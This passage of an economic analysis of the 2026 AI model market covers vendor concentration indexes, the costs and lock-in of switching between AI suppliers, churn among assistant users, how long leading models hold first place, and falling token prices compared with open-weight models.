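SpaceXAI grew fastest. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 percent, an increase of about half in one month. Kharazian expects a three-way contest that will put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices, because SpaceXAI has a strong coding product and a lot of computing power. SpaceXAI's assistant, Grok, had been losing consumers only a few months earlier, so a developer can gain in one market after a setback in the other. One month of growth doesn't show that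 SpaceXAI will catch up, though.

In Ramp's sample, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic receive. On average, a business in that 1 percent pays about 400 times as much as one outside it. The top 1 percent of AI spenders pay a median of $10,200 per employee per month, while the median business pays $16.32.

These heavy spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, so a fall in startup funding could hurt Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service was second at 13.3 percent, up from 0.8 percent in June.

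Such uneven spending also makes market shares hard to estimate from a survey. A random sample of 400 businesses would include about four from the top 1 percent by spending. If three of those four happened to prefer Anthropic, the survey could greatly overstate Anthropic's share of spending. Researchers can reduce this problem by including more large customers, but the result will still depend on relatively few answers.

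### The concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) puts these markets on one scale. For API spending in 2026 the three named developers give:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The last column of the table shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

| What the shares measure | Largest shares | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
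|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant users, May 2026 (Tech Newsday) | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | about 3,030 | 3.3 |
| Assistant web visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | about 3,950 | 2.5 |
| Assistant sessions, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | ChatGPT 81%, every rival below 10% | over 6,500 | 1.5 |
| API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | about 2,770 | 3.6 |
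| API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | about 4,070 | 2.5 |

Leaving out the smaller firms makes little difference to the index. Even if one company had all of the remaining 15.6 percent of assistant users, the index would rise only to about 3,270. For API spending in 2026, the missing 5 percent could add at most 25 points.

All of these scores are well above 1,800, the level above which a market counts as highly concentrated under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines. A market split equally among five or six firms would score close to 1,800. The guidelines treat a merger in a highly concentrated market as probably harmful if it would raise the index by more than 100 points. When two firms with shares of a% and b% merge, the index rises by 2ab, so if OpenAI bought Google's API business, the index would rise by 2 × 31 × 9 = 558, giving regulators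 good grounds to object. But the threshold applies to mergers, and a company doesn't break the law by gaining a large share through selling a better product.

The scores also don't support calling either market winner-take-all yet. ChatGPT's share of sessions comes closest, but its rivals still have 19 percent of the 76 billion monthly sessions, or more than 14 billion. In API spending, the second-largest developer has nearly a third of the market and increased its share last year.

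### Whether the leader can be displaced

The leader of a highly concentrated market can still soon lose its place. At the end of 2023, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, OpenAI and Microsoft contributed 2,421 points to a concentration index for generative AI spending, and nearly all of that spending was on OpenAI's models. The market was highly concentrated, yet within two years Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in API spending. The 2023 figures cover more than APIs, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change is too large for that difference to explain.

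Anthropic could also lose its entire lead without much effect on the index. If customers who account for 12 percent of API spending moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the two developers would each have 43 percent, and the index would fall only from 4,067 to 3,779.

Relatively few customers could erase Anthropic's lead by changing supplier. If API spending were as uneven as AI spending in Ramp's sample, the top 1 percent of businesses would account for 80 percent of it, and 12 percent of the market would be 15 percent of those businesses' spending. One or two businesses in every thousand could then be enough. The biggest spenders also have the most to gain from comparing models carefully, since even a small difference in price or quality is worth a lot to them.

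ChatGPT's use, by contrast, is spread over more than a billion people, so no small group of them could end its lead. It has stayed first since 2022, even as its rivals' growth made the market less concentrated. On Apptopia's figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the index for apps fell from about 4,990 in January 2025 to 2,920 a year later. In API spending, the index rose after the leader changed. Whether the index is rising or falling therefore doesn't show how secure a leader is.

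## What it costs a customer to switch

A leader's hold on the market depends partly on what its customers would lose by leaving. A developer whose customers can leave in an afternoon has to keep winning their business, however large its share. If leaving takes months, the developer can fall behind its rivals or charge more than they do and still keep most of its customers for a while.

### What three customers would lose

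The table compares a person who has used one assistant for a year, a small software firm that calls a model through an API, and a large company whose agents work with its documents.

| Part of the cost | Person | Software firm | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Install another app | Change the key, web address and request format | Reconnect the agents to every document store and program |
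| Rewriting and retesting | Redo a few saved instructions | Rewrite prompts and rerun tests | Retest every workflow, including what agents may change |
| Stored memory | Preferences and old chats | Usually little, since the firm keeps its own records | Notes and routines that agents have built up |
| Habits | Knowing what to ask and how | Knowing where the model fails | Training for staff in many departments |
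| Approval and contracts | The rest of a month's subscription | Sometimes a supplier review | Security and legal reviews, and any committed spending |

Old chats are the smallest of these losses, because a person's old account still works after they switch assistants. They are more likely to miss the old assistant's memory, the stored facts that let it plan a meal without asking about allergies again.

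The software firm can change the connection quickly, but adapting its prompts, the instructions its software sends with each request, takes longer. A prompt that gets short, correctly formatted answers from one model may get long or badly formatted ones from another, so the firm has to rewrite it and test the new model on old cases.

The large company has to do the same work many times over. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, attribute the cost of switching suppliers to workflows, fine-tuning, prompt libraries and connected software. Agents that can change records or send emails also need more careful testing than a chatbot, since their mistakes are harder to undo.

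### How much lock-in is worth

Suppose a customer expects to buy Q units over some period, and switching would cost S. If its supplier charges p per unit and an equally good rival charges r, switching saves (p − r) × Q. The customer gains by leaving once that saving exceeds S, so the supplier can charge at most S/Q more than the rival:

largest price difference = S ÷ Q

Suppose the software firm's engineers cost $100 an hour and would need 5 hours to change the connection, 25 to rewrite prompts and 30 to test the results. The switching cost S is then $6,000. If the firm will use 12,000 million tokens in the next year, its supplier can charge up to $0.50 more per million than an identical rival. Businesses pay an average of about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models, according to Menlo Ventures, so if the rival charged that price, the supplier could charge up to $1.20.

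The premium shrinks quickly as usage grows. A firm with a hundred times the usage and the same $6,000 switching cost would pay at most half a cent extra per million. The switching cost needn't rise with usage, because a program that answers a hundred times as many questions can use the same prompts. The biggest API customers may therefore be the least locked in. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They averaged almost $1.7 billion each, so a 1 percent saving would be worth nearly $17 million per customer, enough to pay for a lot of rewriting. For the large company with agents, the switching cost does rise with usage, because each new department adds documents, permissions and people to retrain.

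If the software firm expects its supplier to match any better offer within three months, it will count only the savings on the 3,000 million tokens it buys in that time. The largest price difference it will accept without switching then rises to $2.00 per million tokens. So when the lead changes often, customers have a reason to stay with their supplier, even if switching is fairly cheap.

The same formula works for a subscription. If setting up a new assistant takes three hours and the person values their time at $20 an hour, S is $60, or $5 a month over a year. Someone paying $20 a month would switch to an identical assistant only if it charged less than $15. Most people pay nothing, though, so a developer that wanted to exploit their reluctance to switch would have to show more ads or tighten the limits on free use.

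Lock-in can also make customers put up with worse service. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a company gains little from monitoring its supplier for failures if it can't credibly threaten to leave. In their worked example, lowering the switching cost from 9 to 1 makes the company monitor more. Its supplier then takes more care, and the chance of harm falls from 37 to 27 percent. The units are arbitrary and nobody has fitted the model to data, but a customer that watches only its token price could miss this risk.

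### What aggregators, open protocols and memory imports remove

Most tools for easier switching remove the smallest parts of the cost. An aggregator saves the software firm the 5 hours spent changing the connection, but not the 55 hours of rewriting and testing. This lowers the firm's switching cost from $6,000 to $5,500, and the largest price difference from 50 to 46 cents.

Demirer and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the aggregator OpenRouter took a fee of 5.5 percent of the credit customers bought. If the firm pays 70 cents per million tokens, its yearly bill is $8,400 and the fee is $462, almost as much as it saves by avoiding one change of connection. The fee makes more sense for a firm that switches several times a year or wants requests to go to a backup model when the first one fails.

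Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) does a similar job for agents. Sacra describes it as a standard way for other software to offer tools and data to AI systems. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, so a company can build one connector to its sales records and use it with all three developers' agents. The company still has to decide what a new agent may read or change, and test whether the agent works as intended. Anthropic's Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for recurring work, are easy to copy for the same reason that prompts are, but instructions that suit Claude may work less well with another model.

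People can move an assistant's memory by asking the old assistant to write down what it knows about them and pasting the answer into the new one. In October 2025, Anthropic began offering a way to import memories into Claude. OpenAI has let people download their ChatGPT conversations since 2023, and Google's Takeout service does the same for Gemini. In the European Union, people also have a legal right to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have provided, though the law doesn't require a rival to accept the file. Pasted facts replace most of what a casual user would miss, but someone with dozens of long-running projects would also have to move the files and instructions for each.

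Customers that buy models through a cloud company can skip part of the approval process when they switch. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through its cloud partners, according to McEachran. A company that buys Claude from Amazon already has a contract with Amazon and has approved Amazon's security, and it can buy GPT-6 Astra there too. Buying through Amazon makes the company less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on Amazon.

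Customers who stay with a developer sometimes have to retest too. Anthropic's prospectus lists the retirement of older models among the risks (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If the software firm's current model is about to be retired and moving to its successor would take 20 hours, leaving would take only 40 hours more than staying. The relevant switching cost is then $4,000, and the largest price difference is 33 cents. A developer that often retires models therefore gives its customers regular chances to switch at a lower cost.

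### Cheap at first, expensive later

Burnat and Davidson cite two classic works on how firms set prices when customers find it costly to leave. Paul Klemperer explained in 1995 how switching costs give a firm power over its existing customers. Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro showed in 1988 how this leads to a pattern called "invest then harvest", in which a firm first sells to customers cheaply, then charges them more once they would find it hard to leave.

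A firm that charges everyone the same price can't both charge locked-in customers extra and win new ones. Suppose a developer's existing customers buy 10 billion units, each of which costs $3 to provide. A rival charges $4.50, and lock-in lets the developer charge its existing customers $2 more, or $6.50. At that price it makes a $35 billion profit from them but wins no new customers. If it charges just under $4.50, it wins the new customers as well.

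| New customers would buy | Earnings at $6.50 | Earnings at just under $4.50 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion units | $35 billion | about $22.5 billion | Harvest |
| 40 billion units | $35 billion | about $75 billion | Invest |

Farrell and Shapiro found that a firm with locked-in customers often concentrates on them and leaves new customers to its rival. Switching costs can therefore help a newcomer get started, because the established firm is reluctant to cut its price for everyone.

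The AI market looks more like the second row of the table because business spending on AI has been growing so fast. Much of that growth comes from existing customers, but even they can choose a supplier for a new project almost as freely as a newcomer, since they have no prompts or tests for it yet. Anthropic's recent price cuts also fit the investing stage, but they don't prove that a harvest will follow, because a developer facing ordinary competition would cut prices too.

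Negotiated contracts let a developer invest in some customers while profiting from others. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic has increasingly offered businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. The discount is an investment in these customers, and the contract stops them from leaving before Anthropic has earned it back.

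### Lock-in through experience

What staff learn about one family of models is harder to transfer than anything in a contract. Xu and colleagues built a two-period mathematical model of this kind of lock-in. In the first period, an established developer (the incumbent) sets a fee for its model and decides how much to publish about it, from documentation and tools to the weights. A deployer then adapts the model for its own product. In the second period, a new developer (the entrant) offers a competing model, and the deployer chooses between them.

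The incumbent faces a dilemma because publishing more helps the deployer now but also makes it easier for the deployer to leave later, since some of the published material can be reused with the entrant's model. Experience with the incumbent's model encourages the deployer to stay, because it makes further adaptation of that model cheaper.

As a made-up example of how the two interact, suppose adapting either model in the second period would cost $100,000, leaving aside fees. Experience lowers the cost of staying with the incumbent by $20,000, to $80,000. If the incumbent has published everything, the cost of adapting the entrant's model falls by $30,000, to $70,000, so the deployer switches. If the incumbent publishes only half as much and the cost of switching falls by only $15,000, to $85,000, the deployer stays.

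Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent chooses among three strategies, depending on how much experience is worth:

- Harvest: when experience is worth little, keeping the deployer isn't worth the trouble. The incumbent publishes everything to encourage use, charges a high fee and lets the deployer go.
- Defend: when experience is worth more, the incumbent keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that leaving stays expensive.
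- Dominate: when experience is worth a great deal, the incumbent charges a low fee. The deployer uses the model more and learns more about it, and the incumbent can then publish more without losing it.

The names are a little confusing, because the strategy that resembles "invest then harvest" is called Dominate. Under Harvest, the incumbent never tries to keep the customer.

In the model, regulators who try to reduce lock-in by making developers publish everything can do more harm than good. An incumbent that was following Dominate could no longer keep the deployer, so it would have no reason to keep its fee low. If it raised the fee, the deployer might do less with the incumbent's AI model in the first period. Xu and colleagues call it an openness trap when this loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with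 other AI models, because the incumbent would then find it harder to keep the deployer even without the publishing requirement.

A company can apply the main lesson without the mathematics by asking how much of what its staff are learning would still be useful with another model. Test cases and records of past mistakes usually would be, but tricks for getting good answers from one version of Claude may not work even with the next.

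The model assumes that the underlying quality of AI models doesn't change. This is a large simplification, because developers release better ones every few months, and a big enough improvement in a rival's model can outweigh a year of experience with the current one. The model also assumes that the deployer picks a single developer in the second period, whereas Cursor and many other real deployers use several at once and learn about all of them.

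### How many businesses use more than one supplier

Ramp's October 2026 figures, which Kharazian reported, imply that at least half of the businesses that paid for AI paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the sample, 44.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for AI at all, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both companies. That is at least 70 percent of OpenAI's customers in the sample.

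A business that pays both OpenAI and Anthropic has already done some of the work of switching. It has two contracts and usually two security approvals, and some of its staff know each product. But an individual employee may use only one of them. If the engineers use Claude Code and the marketing team uses ChatGPT, the business counts as a customer of both, even though neither team has tested the other's product.

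Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. A single model still accounted for more than 90 percent of usage at most of these firms. The economists take this as a sign that firms were trying out other models, not relying on different ones for different tasks.

This finding is weak evidence about switching between developers, because the records of individual firms came from Azure, where OpenAI's models dominated. A firm that used GPT-4o for most requests and a smaller OpenAI model for the rest would count as using several models, and so would a firm that was halfway through an upgrade. The data also end before many businesses had begun using agents heavily.

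A second supplier can hold prices down without making many sales. If a firm sends 95 percent of its tokens to one developer but uses the other 5 percent to keep a rival's model tested and ready, it might need only $2,000 of work to move the rest. In the earlier example, its main supplier could then charge at most 17 cents more per million tokens than the rival.

Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal and became its competitor. Sacra also describes companies that use both developers and shift work between them as new releases come out. Spellbook had an unusually strong reason to leave, but its case shows that a firm whose whole product depends on a model can replace its main supplier.

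### What Anthropic's contracts and retention show

Contracts guarantee little of Anthropic's revenue. About 80 percent of it in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

According to Sacra, at the end of September customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. That is less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. This total grew by 28 percent while quarterly revenue grew by 47 percent, so long contracts weren't keeping up with sales. American accounting rules let companies exclude contracts of a year or less from this figure, so customers may have committed to somewhat more.

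A spending commitment strongly discourages a company from switching until the commitment ends. Suppose a company has promised Anthropic $1 million and has used $400,000 of that when a rival releases a better model. The company owes the other $600,000 whether or not it uses Claude, so more Claude tokens are in effect free until it has used up the commitment. The rival's model would have to be so much better that the company would pay full price for it on top of the $600,000. But the company knows when its contract will end and can test other models before then, so a contract is easier to get out of than a habit.

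Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900 percent combines the effects of customers leaving and customers spending more, so nobody can calculate from it how many left. Suppose 100 customers each spent $1 last year. If 40 of them leave and the other 60 spend $15 each this year, the total is $900 and retention is 900 percent. Retention is also 900 percent if all 100 stay and spend $9 each.

Rijo reports from Anthropic's prospectus that, as of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. Customers of that size can afford to keep testing a second supplier. Smaller customers have more reason not to, and Sacra counts about 40 million of them, who supply 26 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

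### How often people change assistants

Consumers are much more likely than businesses to use only one supplier. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025), a review for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that for most of 2025 fewer than 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big developer's assistant. Only 9 percent of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Cursor. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites Apptopia data showing that by early 2026 one in five people who used AI apps used several. The measures differ, so part of the apparent increase may not be real, but even by the higher figure most people who use AI apps use only one.

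People who use one assistant at a time don't always stay with it. Moore and Moore report that half of ChatGPT's desktop users and a quarter of Gemini's were still using the product after twelve months. Even among paying users, only 68 percent of ChatGPT's and 57 percent of Gemini's remained.

Apptopia's figures for churn, the share of users who stop using an app, give the same ranking. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* reports that ChatGPT had the lowest churn in early 2026, at 25 percent, while Claude and Grok tied at 36 percent. These rates must either cover a period longer than a month or include many people who soon come back. If a quarter of ChatGPT's users left for good every month, only 3 percent would remain after a year, not half.

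Claude's churn had fallen from about 56 percent to about 36 percent. The improvement is larger than it looks, because Claude was also attracting many new users, who usually abandon an app more readily than established ones. Tom Grant of Apptopia took the drop to mean that people were finding lasting value in Claude. Users may also have had more to lose by leaving, because Anthropic had recently added a memory feature to Claude.

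Morning Consult asked people what keeps them from trying another assistant. About 29 percent said they were happy with the one they had, up 4.3 points since January 2026, and no other reason became much more common. Pink concludes that users are becoming more settled in their choice and that newcomers are running out of time to win them over.

That seems too strong. Seven in ten people didn't give this reason, and people who say they are happy with a product may not stay happy when a better one comes along. People were also still changing assistants in the time between the surveys. Among those earning at least $100,000 a year, use of Grok fell from about 17 to 11 percent while use of Claude doubled.

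### Lock-in or contentment

A customer may stay with a model because it is locked in or because it likes the product, and its bills look the same either way. If it thinks its current model is worth v more per unit than the rival's, it will pay up to S/Q + v more per unit to stay, where S is the cost of switching and Q is the number of units it buys. If it pays 50 cents more per unit than the rival charges, an observer can't tell how much of that comes from switching costs and how much from preference. The difference becomes visible when the customer stops preferring its current model, because it will then leave unless it is locked in.

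Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models slipped in practical quality compared with its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026. People disliked several versions of Opus, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers, but they may have taken some of their new work elsewhere. The slowdown is only weak evidence against lock-in, because no company can more than double its revenue every quarter for long, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that summer is a slow season.

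After the US Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, Claude overtook ChatGPT in iPhone downloads in the United States and Canada. When OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, ChatGPT's uninstall rate tripled from a month earlier, according to EMARKETER. These changes had nothing to do with quality, and they show that plenty of people could leave at once when they wanted to. But the uninstall rate may still have been low after tripling, and ChatGPT's app kept growing.

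In October, Anthropic was also still winning businesses that weren't locked in to it. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid Anthropic rose by 1.1 points, while the share that paid OpenAI didn't change. Inertia is more likely to be helping ChatGPT. Its rivals have been gaining users faster, yet it still has most of the sessions, which would fit if people who started with ChatGPT stayed out of habit while more of the newcomers chose something else. But if half of its desktop users leave within a year, the habit can't be very hard to break.

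A price rise would be the best test of switching costs. If a developer charged more for an unchanged model while an equally good one stayed cheap, we could estimate those costs from how many customers stayed. The leading developers have mostly been cutting prices instead, so their customers haven't yet had to choose between paying more and switching.

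## How long a lead lasts: releases, prices and open-weight models

A customer that stays with its current supplier loses more when the best model is further ahead and keeps its lead longer. GPT-4 remained the best available model for about a year. In 2026, a model that reached first place usually lost it within two months, often to a newer model from the same developer.

### Who has held first place

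Demirer and colleagues tracked the top score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, from October 2022 to December 2025. They found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year. A year seems too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at least counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. From about April 2024 the lead changed more often, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each held it briefly. OpenAI then made a large jump with o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Several more reasoning models followed, each with a smaller improvement.

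Rankings from different dates show most of the changes in the leading model during 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led in January, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. GPT-5.5 came out in April, and Claude Opus 4.8 had overtaken it by the time of a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which tracks when models first reached a given score, dates Claude Fable 5's record to June 9 and Fable 5.1's to September 1. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Claude Opus 5 first in late July. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates its tests of the stronger GPT-6 Astra to September 3, so Fable 5.1 led only briefly, if at all. Opus 5.5 matched Astra in October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November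 10, Beijing time, according to IT之家's *全球最强AI模型* (2026).

| Model | Developer | In first place | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 to about April 2024 | 13 months |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | From April 2026 | Under 10 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | To June 9 | Under 10 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 9 to late July | 6 or 7 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Late July to September 1 | About 5 weeks |
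| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 1 to 3 | 2 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 3 to October | Up to 7 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October to November 10 | At least 18 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | From November 10 | Still first on December 3 |

Anthropic seems to have been first from before June 9 until September 3, nearly three months, with four different models. Each model's lead was short, but the company stayed first when it replaced Fable 5 with Opus 5, so its customers could keep using the best model without changing supplier.

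Over a longer period, first place has also moved between companies. Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, counts 12 changes in the leading developer on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. If GPT-4's lead lasted 13 months, the 12 leads since then have averaged about two and a half months. Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds models, so the count could change slightly.

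Some of these leads were too small to matter. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart reported Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 on Epoch's index. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5.5 ahead by 58 to 57 on a new version of its index. Opus 5.5 led only three of that index's nine tests, and five other models, including one from Meta and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the remaining six.

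Fable 5.2 has a clearer lead, with 65 points on the same index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points to reach 62, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. But GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, Kan and colleagues' test of professional work, so even Fable 5.2's lead depends on the test.

The most-used models change quickly too. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had 20 percent of the tokens four months earlier, and that none existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point that year.

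### Faster releases

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of these models into an early period, a reasoning period that began in September 2024, and an agent period that began in 2025. The average time between major releases fell from 213 days in the early period to 120 in the reasoning period and 51 in the agent period.

More frequent releases explain much of why leads have become shorter. Measured in releases, a lead lasts nearly as long as it used to. GPT-4's 13-month lead covered fewer than two releases at the pace of its time, while a lead of two and a half months now covers one and a half, at 51 days per release.

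A shorter lead still gives a developer less time to charge extra for having the best model. If a model cost $1 billion to train and leads for ten weeks, the developer has to earn an extra $100 million a week to recover that cost before losing the lead. But the names Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 suggest that many releases are improvements to an existing model, which may cost much less than a new one.

### Why prices collapse while the best model stays expensive

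In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47 percent a quarter. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks at different dates. In January 2025, getting 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with another OpenAI model.

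The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66 percent a quarter, a rate that would reduce it 75-fold over a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32 percent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Individual models rarely get much cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price the whole time they were on sale, and that a new version often started at its predecessor's price. In a given week, closed models had a 0.9 percent chance of changing price, weighted by usage, against 10.5 percent for open-weight models. The price of a given level of quality falls mainly because developers release cheaper models that match older, more expensive ones.

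Artificial Analysis' results from October 27 and mid-November show how this can happen while the top model becomes more expensive. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the new leader's cost as the highest of the 73 models it compares.

| Cost per task on the index | October 27 | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 57 | $6.24 (GPT-6 Astra) | About $0.94 (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
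| The highest score available | $10.04 (Claude Opus 5.5, 58) | $26.54 (Claude Fable 5.2, 65) |

The table somewhat overstates the fall in price, because GPT-6.1 Sol already scored 55 in October for $1.27 a task. A customer willing to accept a score two points lower could pay a fifth as much even then.

Fable 5.2 costs so much per task largely because it used 275 million output tokens across all the tests, compared with a median of 73 million. Customers can choose a lower effort setting, which makes a model compute for less time. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at $0.98 a task on its lowest setting and 58 at $10.04 a task on its highest.

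Few jobs justify the highest price. Suppose the index scores were success rates, so that Fable 5.2 completed 65 tasks in 100 and GPT-6.2 Sol completed 57. Fable would cost $25.60 more per task and prevent eight failures per 100 tasks. It would be worth using only if a failure cost more than $320, or a little over three hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. A software company might pay that to avoid a serious bug, but a shop answering questions about deliveries wouldn't.

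Average token prices are harder to interpret than prices at a fixed quality. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. Customers weren't simply moving to cheap models, because the share of spending on what Ramp classes as frontier models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) rose from 67.7 to 69.5 percent in October.

The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent between early January and late November, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents account for part of this fall. They produced 79 percent of the tokens in November, up from 19 percent in December 2025, and they repeatedly send the model the same instructions and files. Much of that text qualifies for the cache discount, and OpenRouter's customers pay almost eight times as much for new input as for cached input. A customer whose cached share of input rose from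 zero to 90 percent would pay 79 percent less per input token on average, even if listed prices stayed the same.

Customers have spent more in total even though tokens have become cheaper. Over the same period, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold. Since early October, though, weekly spending has grown more slowly than usage. OpenRouter suggests customers may be managing their AI costs more carefully.

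### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

Open-weight models handled 31 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending. These shares imply that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

Open-weight models have far larger shares on OpenRouter than in Menlo Ventures' estimates, which put them at 19 percent of businesses' tokens and 4 percent of their spending. The figures differ because the two samples cover very different customers. A large company that mostly uses Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through its cloud contract, so much of the demand for closed models never reaches OpenRouter. Dozens of companies host open-weight models, and an aggregator is a convenient way to choose among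 those companies. Menlo Ventures' estimates have the opposite bias because it surveyed American business decision-makers, which left out hobbyists, many tiny startups and the rest of the world.

People also use open-weight models heavily outside OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs such models for other companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August.

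Both sources also show usage growing much faster than revenue. In Menlo Ventures' figures from a year earlier, open-weight models accounted for 11 percent of businesses' tokens and 6 percent of their spending. Their share of usage then grew while their share of spending fell, because their average price dropped to about a third of its earlier level. Chinese models received 89 percent of what American businesses spent on open-weight models, and Moonshot's Kimi alone received 61 percent.

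In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok says he thinks open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers' own models are quickly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. If closed models' prices fell 13-fold a year, they would take about 11 months to fall by 90 percent. That wouldn't close the gap, because open-weight models are getting cheaper too.

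Spending can also move between closed-model developers. On November 30, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). One day's spending on one service is weak evidence of either company's total revenue. Still, Anthropic had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index at the time, so the developer with the top-ranked model doesn't always attract the most spending.

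### How many months open-weight models are behind

The best open-weight models were between three and seven months behind the best closed ones in late 2026, depending on the test. Raschka's estimate is at the low end. For each open-weight model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

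The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so Raschka's figures show no steady trend.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each period. It took nearly 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the time halves in each period. But three examples are very few, and the result depends on which model starts the period. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and open-weight models needed six months to match it.

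They also argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed-model developer makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. If so, a small gap may only mean that the last breakthrough was some time ago, and the next one could make the gap much wider.

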